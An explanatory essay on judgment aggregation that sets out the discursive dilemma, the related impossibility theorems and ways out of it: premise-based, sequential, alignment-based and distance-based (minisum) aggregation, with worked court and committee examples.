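# Escape routes from the discursive dilemma: premise-based, sequential and distance-based aggregation

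## The discursive dilemma and the conditions behind it

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no views on connected questions into one set of views for the group. Courts, hiring committees, expert panels and political parties writing a programme all face this task. The subject draws on law, philosophy and economics. Most of it grew out of what philosophers call the discursive dilemma, in which a majority vote can produce a collective position that contradicts itself even though each person reasons consistently.

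The standard example is a civil case before three judges. The plaintiff alleges a breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable (r) if and only if a valid contract was in place (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q). Write 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and suppose the judges see the case like this:

| | p: valid contract | q: breach | r: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
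| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the judgments in the majority row violate it. If the court announced them, it would be telling the defendant that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that nothing is owed. This happens because different pairs of judges make up the majorities for p and for q, and only Judge 1 is in both pairs.

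The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager started the modern discussion with a criminal appeal in *Unpacking the Court* (1986). The defendant gives two grounds for overturning a conviction, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury, and either would be enough. One judge accepts only the confession argument, another accepts only the jury argument, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses two to one, so voting issue by issue upholds the conviction, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair. The contract case comes from their paper *The One and the Many* (1993), which called the problem the doctrinal paradox and recommended that judges take a "metavote" on which voting method to use. Poisson made similar observations in 1837, as did the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment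 Aggregation*.

The lawyers saw this as a clash between two procedures, since the contract defendant is liable if the court votes on the issues but not if it votes on the outcome. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, hence "discursive", and not only in courts. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a choice between two flawed options, which is not strictly a paradox. It can follow the majority on every question and risk incoherence, or it can stay coherent and overrule the majority on at least one question.

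List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, but no worker favours forgoing the pay rise.

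### The conditions and the theorem

We need some definitions to ask whether a rule other than majority voting could avoid this problem. The *agenda* is the set of propositions, with their negations, on which the group must judge. For the court, it contains p, q, r and the negation of each. A *judgment set* consists of the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts, and a *profile* is the list of all members' judgment sets. An *aggregation rule* takes a profile and returns a judgment set for the group. *Propositionwise majority voting* considers each proposition separately and accepts it if more than half the members do.

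The law tying r to p and q is an *integrity constraint*, a formula that any collective outcome must satisfy. The easiest way to impose it is to define r as "p and q". A judge then has four possible positions: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0).

List and Pettit's theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule must handle every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets.
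- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgment set must be consistent and complete. Complete means that the group accepts either the proposition or its negation for every pair on the agenda.
- *Anonymity*: the outcome stays the same if the members swap judgment sets among themselves, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on members' verdicts on that proposition, and the same pattern of votes gives the same verdict on every proposition.

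List and Pettit also require deductive closure, which means that the group must accept every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it accepts. They need this requirement because their notion of consistency forbids only accepting a proposition together with its negation. If consistency instead means that all the accepted propositions could be true together, a complete and consistent set is automatically closed.

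Systematicity, the most questionable of the conditions, combines two requirements. The first, *independence*, is that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on members' verdicts on that proposition. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, recounts a decent argument that independence stops whoever draws up the agenda from changing the verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others. The second requirement, that all propositions get the same treatment, is harder to defend. Mongin finds little to recommend it beyond the fact that many voting rules satisfy it, and a court may have good reason to treat findings of fact differently from the final ruling.

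The theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when the group has at least two members and the agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and their negations.

The proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Suppose the number of members n is odd and at least three. Let (n−1)/2 of them accept both p and q, one accept only p, one accept only q, and the remaining (n−3)/2 accept neither. Then p and q each have (n−1)/2 + 1 = (n+1)/2 supporters. The proposition not-(p and q) also has (n+1)/2 supporters, namely the two members who accept only one of p and q and the (n−3)/2 who accept neither. So the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. Rejecting them commits a group with complete judgments to not-p, not-q and "p and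 q", which is also inconsistent. For even n, suppose the group is split equally on p. Then p and not-p have equal support, so the group must either accept both, which violates consistency, or reject both, which violates completeness.

The case of even n is easy to prove because it only uses ties, and List and Pettit point out that their result doesn't depend on them. The main argument is for odd n, and it doesn't assume that the group decides by majority. A rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity amounts to a list of head counts at which a proposition passes, and the proof rules out every such list, including two-thirds rules, unanimity and even a rule that adopts the minority's view. With n = 3, the profile in the proof is the contract case.

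### From equal votes to dictatorship

Anonymity excludes many aggregation rules, including those that give a chair two votes or the most experienced judge extra weight. Allowing unequal votes does not solve the problem. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) shows that, without anonymity, the only rules satisfying universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed person's judgment set, and inverse dictatorships, in which it always adopts the exact opposite of one person's judgment set.

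This holds for any *minimally connected* agenda. Such an agenda must contain an inconsistent set of at least three propositions that becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. It must also contain an inconsistent set, minimal in the same sense, that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. For the court, the set {p, q, not-r} meets both requirements. Any two of its members can be true together, and negating p and q gives {not-p, not-q, not-r}, the position of a judge who rejects everything. The court is left with only dictatorship, because inverse dictatorship would turn (1,0,0) into (0,1,1), which makes the defendant liable without a valid contract.

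Dietrich and List also prove a version that weakens systematicity to independence and adds the *unanimity principle*, by which the group must accept any proposition that all its members accept. Again only dictatorships satisfy the conditions, but the agenda needs denser logical links. One proposition conditionally entails another if it forces the other when combined with further agenda propositions that are compatible with the first proposition and, separately, with the negation of the second. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other (leaving aside tautologies and contradictions). This result applies to agendas that are both minimally connected and path-connected. One of them is the agenda of all statements of the form "x is better than y" for three or more options, so Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about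 combining preference rankings follows as a special case, at least for rankings without ties.

The court's agenda is not path-connected if the judges take the law as fixed. The chains from not-p reach not-r and not-q but never p. Independence need not lead to dictatorship here, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this agenda among those where it does. Suppose the court accepts p, q or r only if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts the negation. All the judges accept r exactly when they all accept both p and q, so the verdicts always fit the law. The rule satisfies independence, unanimity and even anonymity. It breaks systematicity, since one vote is enough for not-p while p needs them all, and it gives every judge a veto over liability. The agenda becomes path-connected if the judges must also vote on the legal doctrine itself, "r if and only if p and q". Mongin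 shows that independence and unanimity then allow only dictatorship.

### Two simple exits and their price

A court of three is too small to show some of the differences between rules, because with three judges anything stricter than a two-thirds majority is already unanimity. The comparisons from here on use a court of seven:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two judges | 1 | 0 | 0 |
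| Two judges | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes in favour | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The dilemma is the same as before. Majorities of five accept p and q, and a majority of four rejects r.

Dictatorship solves the problem by giving up anonymity. If one judge is the authority, the court's position is as coherent as that judge's, but the other six judges' votes have no effect. If the authority holds (1,0,0), for example, the court finds that there was no breach, even though five of the seven judges think there was. List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement in which the authority steps in only when the majority verdicts are inconsistent, perhaps subject to appeal, and they think company directors often play roughly this part. This arrangement gives up systematicity as well as anonymity, because the court's finding on q can now depend on how the judges voted on p and r.

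Supermajority voting keeps votes equal and gives up completeness instead. The group accepts a proposition only if its support exceeds a high threshold, and takes no view if neither the proposition nor its negation has enough support. List and Pettit report that requiring support above (k−1)/k guarantees consistency when the agenda has k proposition-negation pairs. For the court, k is 3, so the threshold is two-thirds.

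To see why, suppose the court accepted an inconsistent set of propositions. Since p and not-p can't both have more than two-thirds support, the set contains at most one proposition from each of the three pairs, and so at most three in total. Fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so even if no judge rejects more than one, at least one judge must accept the entire set. But every judge is consistent, so this can't happen. The threshold has to be strictly above two-thirds because in the court of three, p, q and not-r each have exactly two-thirds support and are together inconsistent.

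A proposition now needs five votes on the court of seven. The court accepts that there was a contract (p) and that the defendant breached it (q), with five votes each. It accepts neither that the defendant is liable (r), which gets three votes, nor that the defendant is not liable (not-r), which gets four. The court therefore doesn't decide the question the parties brought to it.

The court could fill the gap by adding whatever follows from its findings, but it would then hold the defendant liable on three votes out of seven and violate systematicity, since r would pass with less support than not-r had. The threshold also rises with the size of the agenda. The workers deciding about the electrocution guard have four pairs and need more than three-quarters, which for three people means unanimity. With ten pairs, any group needs more than nine-tenths. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment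 Aggregation By Quota Rules*, extend the analysis to rules with different thresholds for different propositions and work out which thresholds secure which kinds of collective rationality. List and Pettit think the incompleteness that supermajority rules allow is seldom harmless, and that a group able to act only on broad agreement would be left in "a state of suspended animation".

The remaining routes keep votes equal and give up a different condition. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and q and derive r by logic. List (2002) observes in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that this procedure violates systematicity. Specifically, it gives up the independence part of that condition, because the verdict on r no longer depends on the votes on r. Independence is also given up by sequential priority procedures, which take propositions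 in a fixed order and let earlier decisions bind later ones, and by distance-based rules, which select the consistent position nearest to the members' whole judgment sets. The conclusion-based procedure, a vote on r alone, gives up completeness, since the court takes no view on p or q. Finally, a group can keep majority voting unchanged if it gives up universal domain and requires unidimensional alignment, which means that the members can be ordered so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it.

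## Deciding some propositions first: premise-based and sequential procedures

The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures lead to opposite rulings in the court of seven. If the judges vote on the premises, the defendant is found liable, even though four judges disagree. If they vote only on liability, the defendant wins four to three. The court doesn't contradict itself under either procedure, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other.

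### Pettit's case for voting on the reasons

Pettit argues for the premise-based procedure from the position of the people a decision affects. He works in the republican tradition of political thought, which holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Governments, courts and employers sometimes have to interfere, but people are protected if they can contest the decision, which means asking for the reasons, disputing them and getting a fair hearing. Contesting a decision only works if the decision-maker is answerable to the reasons it gives. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable" and describes it as "an interlocutor whose words can be taken at face value".

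A court that votes on premises can give reasons for its verdict, and those reasons can be challenged. The losing defendant can ask why, learn that the court found a contract and a breach, and appeal by showing that there was no breach. If a plaintiff loses under the conclusion-based procedure and asks which element of the claim was missing, the court as a body has no answer. Polling the judges on each element would contradict the verdict, because most of them think there was a contract and most think there was a breach. Bovens and Rabinowicz argue similarly in *Democracy and Argument* that citizens can attack a government's decision through its premises only if the premises are on the public record.

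Each judge could publish their own reasons, as appeal judges often do, but Pettit replies that groups outlast their members and that many groups have too many members for anyone to question individually. He also objects that a vote on the conclusion depends on how far the majorities for the premises overlap, and that this overlap isn't a reason. Suppose five of the seven judges accept that there was a contract and five accept that it was breached. If they are the same five, the defendant loses five to two. If only three judges are in both majorities, the defendant wins four to three. The support for each premise is the same in both cases, so the difference gives the parties nothing to argue about. This objection seems a bit quick, though, because the overlap is also the number of judges who think the defendant should pay, which is relevant to whether the defendant should pay.

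Pettit's argument best fits groups with agreed criteria, such as a promotions committee or a trust bound by its founder's instructions. He thinks other groups will eventually face the same choice, because past judgments accumulate and constrain later ones. For example, a party that has promised lower taxes and more spending in some areas has limited what it can consistently say about the rest of the budget.

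### The case for voting on the outcome alone

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives an example that counts against the premise-based procedure. Three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough. But two of the three legislators reject each reason, so under the premise-based procedure the legislature refuses to protect a habitat that every member wants to protect.

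The conclusion-based procedure avoids this, and its defenders don't see the missing reasons as a defect. On what List calls the minimal liberal account, a group needs to agree on what to do but can often leave the reasons private. People may never agree on the reasons, and an official reason can alienate people who support the policy. An atheist who supports protecting the habitat may object to a law declaring that the state protects it out of respect for God's creation.

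Pettit discusses a similar case, a variant of Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal in which the two grounds for a retrial are inadmissible evidence and a forced confession. He admits that refusing the retrial looks wrong and suggests three ways for the court to grant it. The court could treat the majority in favor of a retrial as a sign that one of the votes on the grounds needs revising. It could vote on "there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single question. Or it could dismiss a ground of appeal only if the judges reject it unanimously.

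The unanimity suggestion keeps the premise-based procedure and changes the threshold. The other two depart further from it, because a vote on the combined question is in effect a vote on the conclusion, and revising a ground to fit the outcome means reasoning from the conclusion back to the premises. Pettit accepts such backwards reasoning, since his main demand is that the group as a whole be consistent. But then a group that wants to be conversable doesn't always have to give priority to its premises.

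The two procedures could disagree fairly often. Suppose there are two premises, both needed for the conclusion, and each member accepts each premise independently with probability 0.6. A member then accepts both with probability only 0.36, so a large group will almost certainly accept both premises and reject the conclusion. List shows that this happens for any probability between 0.5 and about 0.71. If every combination of individual judgments is equally likely, the procedures disagree in about a quarter of cases in large groups. If every probability distribution over the possible judgment sets is equally likely, they disagree in an eighth. These calculations don't measure how often real committees run into the problem, because real members' judgments are rarely independent or evenly spread.

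### Which procedure people prefer

Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people about a case in which seven administrators must decide whether to move an employee to a position that calls for someone young and trilingual. Four think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both. Participants saw the two voting procedures side by side and rated on a five-point scale which one they agreed with more.

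There were four versions of the story, and each participant read one. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted. The criteria were either fairly compatible (young and trilingual) or harder to combine (young and experienced in managing teams). These are the shares of participants who preferred a separate vote on each criterion, which is the procedure that gives the employee the position:

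| | Position nobody wants | Coveted position |
|---|---|---|
| Young and trilingual | 35% | 50% |
| Young and experienced | 42% | 52% |

Support for the premise-based procedure rose when it led to a promotion and fell when it led to a bad job. Bonnefon interprets this as a leniency effect, a preference for whichever procedure treats the person better. Participants' ratings of simplicity mattered more, with an effect size of 0.16 on a measure of explained variation, compared with 0.015 for the type of job and 0.005 for the compatibility of the criteria. Participants tended to find the single vote simpler.

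Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedure when the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' verdicts on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". The pattern was the same as before, with four votes for each quality and two experts voting for both. Asked whether the employee was competent and motivated, 61% went with the separate votes and said yes. Later they saw an identical table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated", and only 45% went with the separate votes. A second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or", so under the positive wording the vote on the whole statement now favoured the employee. In this experiment, 57% followed that vote under the positive wording and 44% under the negative. Everyone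 saw the positive version first, which may have affected the results, although Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

Bodanza, Freidin and colleagues (2018), in *Modulation of the leniency bias in the discursive dilemma*, found the leniency effect in a hiring decision too. Three people had formed opinions on two skills of a candidate, and participants tended to choose the procedure that led to hiring. The effect shrank when the experimenters gave the participant the role of a juror with a negative opinion of the candidate's skills. In a further experiment, a negative opinion had this effect only when it matched a majority against the candidate on the premises, and a majority against the candidate on the conclusion was not enough.

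Bodanza and Freidin (2021) point out in *Behavior in the analysis of reason based collective decisions* that there are few such experiments. Still, the existing ones make it hard to defend either procedure by appeal to intuition, because people's intuitions depend on who benefits. The results also suggest that a group should choose its procedure before it knows the votes. Otherwise a "metavote" of the kind Kornhauser and Sager recommend could become another vote on the outcome.

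Some evidence suggests that going through the premises has a different advantage. Bonnefon cites Hastie and colleagues, who found that juries deliberated more carefully and were more satisfied when they discussed the facts before the verdict. In an experiment by Kameda, people who disagreed with the group's final judgment accepted it more readily if the group had deliberated element by element. These findings concern how a group discusses a case, and a group could discuss the premises first and still vote only on the conclusion.

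### Which propositions are the premises?

It isn't always as obvious as it has been so far which propositions are premises. Suppose C is true if and only if A and B are both true or both false. Then the truth values of any two of the three propositions determine the third, so there is no logical reason to call one pair the premises rather than another.

Imagine seven economists making a forecast. A is "wages will rise sharply", B is "prices will rise sharply", and C is "wages and prices will move together", meaning that both will rise sharply or neither will. Their judgments have the same pattern as those of the court of seven:

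| | A: wages | B: prices | C: together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three economists | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two economists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two economists | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes in favour | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

If A and B are the premises, the panel accepts them and concludes that wages and prices will both rise sharply. If A and C are the premises, the panel accepts A, rejects C and concludes that prices will not rise sharply. The two choices of premises give opposite verdicts on B and C, although no economist has changed their mind. With B and C as premises, the panel would predict that prices will rise sharply and wages won't.

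One can reply that the subject matter often supplies an order even when logic doesn't. In contract law, liability requires a contract and a breach, so a judge who first decided that the defendant need not pay and then inferred that there was no breach would be reasoning backwards. Scientific and technical questions often have a similar structure. Whether a town floods depends on the rainfall and the height of its levee, so an expert panel has good reason to vote on those two variables and derive the answer about flooding from them.

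But the economists can't use this reply. Higher wages push up prices, and higher prices lead workers to demand higher wages, so neither variable is basic. The same is true wherever variables depend on each other, as the numbers of predators and prey do. A panel can still pick a pair of premises and apply the procedure, but its choice of premises will decide part of the forecast. The panel therefore needs another justification for that choice.

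### Taking propositions in sequence

The premise-based procedure is a sequential priority procedure that takes the premises first and the conclusion last. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives a formal model of sequential procedures, which works as follows:

1. Put the propositions on the agenda in some order.
2. Find the group's initial verdict on each one, for example by majority vote.
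3. Go through the propositions in order. If the decisions made so far imply that the next proposition is true or that it is false, adopt what they imply, whatever the initial verdict was. Otherwise adopt the initial verdict.

The group can't contradict itself, because it never accepts anything that conflicts with what it has already accepted. The propositions might be ordered by time, as when a court follows precedent or a government would lose credibility by breaking a promise, or by importance, with the weightiest first. List notes that a group could instead revise old decisions to fit new ones, but his results concern groups that stick to what they have decided.

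On the court of seven, whichever proposition comes last loses its majority:

| Order | Outcome | Overruled majority |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | contract, breach, liable | 4 of 7 against liability |
| r, p, q | not liable, contract, no breach | 5 of 7 for breach |
| r, q, p | not liable, breach, no contract | 5 of 7 for a contract |

The outcome is *path-dependent*, meaning that it changes when the group takes the same propositions in another order. In List's main example, adapted from Pettit, a three-member government must decide whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. Everyone agrees that the budget can cover two of the spending increases, but that all three would require a tax rise.

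| | Education | Health care | Defence | Tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the government votes on taxes first. It unanimously rejects the tax rise, then approves more money for education and for health care by two votes to one each. More money for defence also has a two-to-one majority, but the government has already committed to two spending increases and no tax rise, so it must reject the defence increase. This outcome matches member 1's position exactly.

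Now suppose it takes taxes last. It approves all three spending increases, and these commit it to a tax rise that every member rejects.

When the contract court votes on the premises, it cannot find liability if all seven judges reject it. A judge who rejects liability accepts at most one of the two premises, so the premises would get at most seven votes between them, and two majorities of four need eight. This guarantee fails with three premises, which is why voting on the premises could lead the workers in List and Pettit's example to approve a pay sacrifice that none of them wanted.

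### When the order matters

List shows that two orders can give opposite verdicts on a proposition if and only if some of the initially accepted propositions, consistent among themselves, imply it, while others, also consistent among themselves, imply its negation. The government initially accepts three spending increases that together imply a tax rise, and it also accepts that there should be no tax rise, so its final verdict on the tax rise depends on which side of the conflict it considers first. Without such a conflict, different orders cannot produce opposite verdicts, because everything the group accepts either has initial support or follows from propositions that do.

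In a milder kind of path-dependence, one order leads to a verdict and another leaves the question open. This happens when the initial verdicts are consistent but the group doesn't accept everything that follows from them. If the court of seven requires more than two-thirds support, it accepts p and q and has no initial verdict on r. It then finds the defendant liable if it takes p and q first and leaves liability undecided if it takes r first, but no order leads it to find the defendant not liable.

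The result about opposite verdicts also applies to individuals. List imagines someone who finds it plausible that young people should be free to choose their own path after school and that this rules out compulsory national service, but also that national service reduces youth crime and that this would justify making it compulsory. This person can reach either conclusion, depending on which propositions they consider first. They can resolve the conflict by thinking further and giving up at least one of these views. A group can't always do the same, because each member's views may already be consistent.

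List shows that replacing majority voting with another way of reaching the group's initial verdicts does not, in general, stop the order of decisions from affecting the outcome. Suppose the rule counts all members equally, applies the same test to every proposition, and must lead to a decision on everything. If the agenda contains p, q and "p and q", the order then changes the outcome on at least one profile, though many profiles cause no trouble. This follows from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem. If the outcome never depended on the order, it would always match the initial verdicts, so these would have to be consistent and complete on every profile, which the theorem rules out.

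### Choosing the order and voting falsely

Path-dependence lets whoever sets the order influence the outcome without changing anyone's mind. In the government example, a chair who wants more defence spending can put the three spending proposals first and taxes last, while one who opposes it can put taxes first and defence last.

An agreed order would remove this power, but members could still gain by voting against their own views. Suppose the government has agreed to vote on taxes, education, health care and defence, in that order. Member 3 wants more money for both health care and defence, and cares most about defence. If everyone votes honestly, the defence increase fails. But if member 3 votes against the health care increase, it fails two to one, which leaves room in the budget for the defence increase to pass.

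List also argues that no member has a reason to misreport their views at a profile where the order makes no difference. He assumes that extra votes for a proposition never hurt it, and that members never prefer an outcome that is further from their own views on some propositions and no closer on any. He reasons that if the order doesn't matter, the outcome is the initial verdict on each proposition, and a false vote can only push a verdict away from what the voter believes.

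The proof assumes that the outcome still matches the initial verdicts after the false vote, but this can fail. Suppose three judges hold (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) on p, q and r. The majority position is (0,1,0), which is consistent, so the order makes no difference. Now suppose the court decides r first, then p, then q, and the judge who holds (0,0,0) cares most about rejecting q. By reporting (1,0,0) instead, this judge creates a majority for p and turns the profile into the original contract case. The court rejects r, accepts p and must then reject q, as the judge wanted. List's conclusion therefore needs the stronger condition that the order makes no difference at the honest profile or at any profile that a member could produce by misreporting.

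## Staying near the majority: aligned opinions and distance-based rules

The premise-based and sequential procedures stay consistent by overruling a majority somewhere. That is only necessary when the majority verdicts conflict, and there is a simple pattern of opinion under which they never do. Suppose the last two judges on the court of seven change their minds about the breach and now reject everything:

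| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two judges | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two judges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes in favour | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The majority position is now (1,0,0), a contract without a breach, which fits the law. This result follows from List's condition of unidimensional alignment, which the judges meet because in every column those who accept are all on one side of those who reject. The accepting side can differ between propositions, as long as the order of the judges stays the same.

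The fourth judge is in the middle. If this judge accepts a proposition, so do all three judges on at least one side, which makes a majority of at least four. The same goes for rejection. The median judge therefore agrees with the majority on every proposition, and because that judge's position is consistent, the court's is too. A group with an even number of members has two people in the middle. It accepts whatever both of them accept, and leaves a proposition open only if the vote on it is tied.

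The seven judges in the original court can't be lined up like this. Those who reject p would have to stand at one end and those who reject q at the other, with the (1,1,1) judges between them. But then the judges who reject r would be on both sides of those who accept it.

List also proves that, on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent, deductively closed verdicts on everything except ties. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether a proposition passes depends only on how many members accept it. Suppose k votes were enough to pass a proposition but some larger number l were not. Take an aligned profile in which k members accept both p and q, and another l − k accept only q. Then "p and q" passes with k votes, so the group must also accept q, which follows from it. But q fails, because it has l votes.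 Extra votes therefore cannot make a proposition fail, and since exactly one of p and not-p must pass unless they tie, the threshold has to be a bare majority. The proof also covers any wider range of profiles that includes the aligned ones, so weakening the alignment condition would not allow a different rule.

### Weaker conditions and numerical estimates

Dietrich and List (2010) give one such weaker condition, value-restriction, in *Majority Voting on Restricted Domains*. Take any inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda that becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. Value-restriction requires each such set to contain two propositions that nobody in the group accepts together. This is enough to keep the majority judgments consistent, because any two majorities have at least one person in common. If each proposition in the set had majority support, somebody would accept both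 of those two propositions.

The original court of three fails this test because each pair of propositions in the conflict {p, q, not-r} has a judge who accepts both. Judge 1 accepts p and q, judge 2 accepts p and not-r, and judge 3 accepts q and not-r. On the contract agenda, value-restriction and alignment are equivalent, and both require that at least one of (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) has no supporters. The two conditions differ on other agendas. If three people vote on three unconnected questions and each says yes to a different one, value-restriction holds, but the three can't be lined up because each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

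Neither condition is necessary for a consistent majority. If five judges hold (1,1,1), one holds (1,0,0) and one holds (0,1,0), both conditions fail and the majority position is still (1,1,1). If each judge is independently and equally likely to hold any of the four lawful positions, three judges are aligned about 91% of the time, seven about 38% and twenty-one less than 1%. Yet even in very large groups, majority voting produces an inconsistent result only about a quarter of the time.

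Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the idea to numerical estimates. In their example, three experts forecast a country's GDP per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
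| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

The median forecasts for the first two variables imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, not 2,900 billion. The medians would be consistent if the profile were *comonotonic*, meaning that, for any two experts, one has estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. One expert would then have the median estimate on every variable, and the panel would adopt that expert's forecast, which is consistent. Expert 2 violates this condition by giving the lowest estimate for productivity and the highest for employment.

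For yes-or-no questions, comonotonicity is stricter than alignment because the judges who accept must be on the same side of the ordering for every question. Judges holding (1,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) are aligned but not comonotonic. But comonotonicity also keeps other quantile rules consistent, so a cautious panel could adopt the lower-quartile estimate of each variable.

### Where alignment could come from

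List suggests that alignment could arise if the members agree on what they disagree about. For example, legislators might see several trade bills as a single dispute about how open the economy should be. Each legislator then has a position on that scale, and each bill has a threshold that separates supporters from opponents. Deliberation might produce this structure without bringing anyone closer to agreement on the bills.

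It's harder to see how this would help the contract court. Whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it are separate questions, and judges who understand what is in dispute can still hold (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Discussion can even destroy alignment. Judges who hold (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,0,0) are aligned, but if the third is persuaded that there was a breach, the original dilemma returns. A group that relies on alignment therefore needs another rule for cases where opinions aren't aligned.

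### Belief merging

Distance-based rules work on every profile. They come from belief merging, a field of computer science that seeks to combine databases, sensor readings or expert opinions that contradict each other. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) review the field's methods in *Logic Based Merging*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their framework as the standard one.

An operator in this framework selects only from outcomes that satisfy an integrity constraint. It measures the distance from each of these outcomes to each member's view, usually with the Hamming distance, which is the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. It then combines the distances into an overall ranking and selects the closest outcome or outcomes. Members needn't have a view on every proposition, since the operator can measure from the nearest complete position compatible with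 their beliefs.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez set out nine postulates for merging. The result must satisfy the constraint, and it must be consistent if the constraint is. If the members' beliefs are compatible with each other and with the constraint, the result is all of them together. Rewording a belief without changing its meaning doesn't change the result, and a merger of two members' views can't favour one of them. Two postulates together require that if two subgroups would separately select some of the same outcomes, the whole group selects exactly those. The last two together require that if the constraint is tightened and some of the selected outcomes still satisfy it, the operator selects exactly those.

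These postulates leave open how to combine the distances. *Majority operators* satisfy a further postulate, that a subgroup's view prevails if enough people who share it join the group. Adding up the distances gives a majority operator. *Arbitration operators* are designed to spread dissatisfaction evenly. The main example is *leximax*, which compares candidates by their largest distance, breaking ties by the second largest, and so on.

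Suppose two friends want to give someone a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither. Giving both puts the three friends at distances 0, 0 and 2, while giving only the book puts all three at distance 1. Minimising the total distance means giving both (2 against 3), but leximax selects giving just one, because nobody is then more than 1 away.

Leximax may work well for choosing a present, but it can give strange results in a legal case. Suppose six judges hold (1,1,1) and one holds (0,0,0). Then (1,1,1) is at distance 3 from the dissenter, whereas (1,0,0) is at most 2 from anyone. Leximax therefore rejects liability, although six of the seven judges accept it, and ties on which premise to reject. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) proves that minimax, a simpler rule that looks only at the largest distance,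 can also overrule a consistent majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a group making judgments usually cares more about getting the right answer than about spreading disappointment fairly, which is a reason to use the sum of distances.

### The minisum rule

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, proposed merging as a way out of the dilemma. The legal doctrine becomes the integrity constraint, which rules out the contradictory position (1,1,0). The court then uses the *minisum rule* to choose the lawful position with the smallest total Hamming distance to the judges' positions. Pigozzi and Hartmann, in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*, point out that this rule needs no list of premises, unlike the premise-based procedure, and gives a verdict on every proposition, unlike the conclusion-based one.

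These are the totals for the original courts of three and seven:

| Candidate | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 10 |
| (0,1,0) | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 10 |
| (0,0,0) | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 13 |

The court of seven finds the defendant liable. The court of three has a three-way tie between its members' own positions.

A candidate's total distance is the number of individual votes that go against it, so following the majority on every proposition gives the smallest possible total. If the majority position is consistent, minisum selects it. If not, at least one majority must be overruled, and overruling a majority adds its margin to the total. On the court of seven, the majorities for p and q are five to two, a margin of 3, and the majority against r is four to three, a margin of 1. Overruling the majority on r therefore restores consistency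 with the smallest increase. On the court of three, every margin is 1, which explains the tie.

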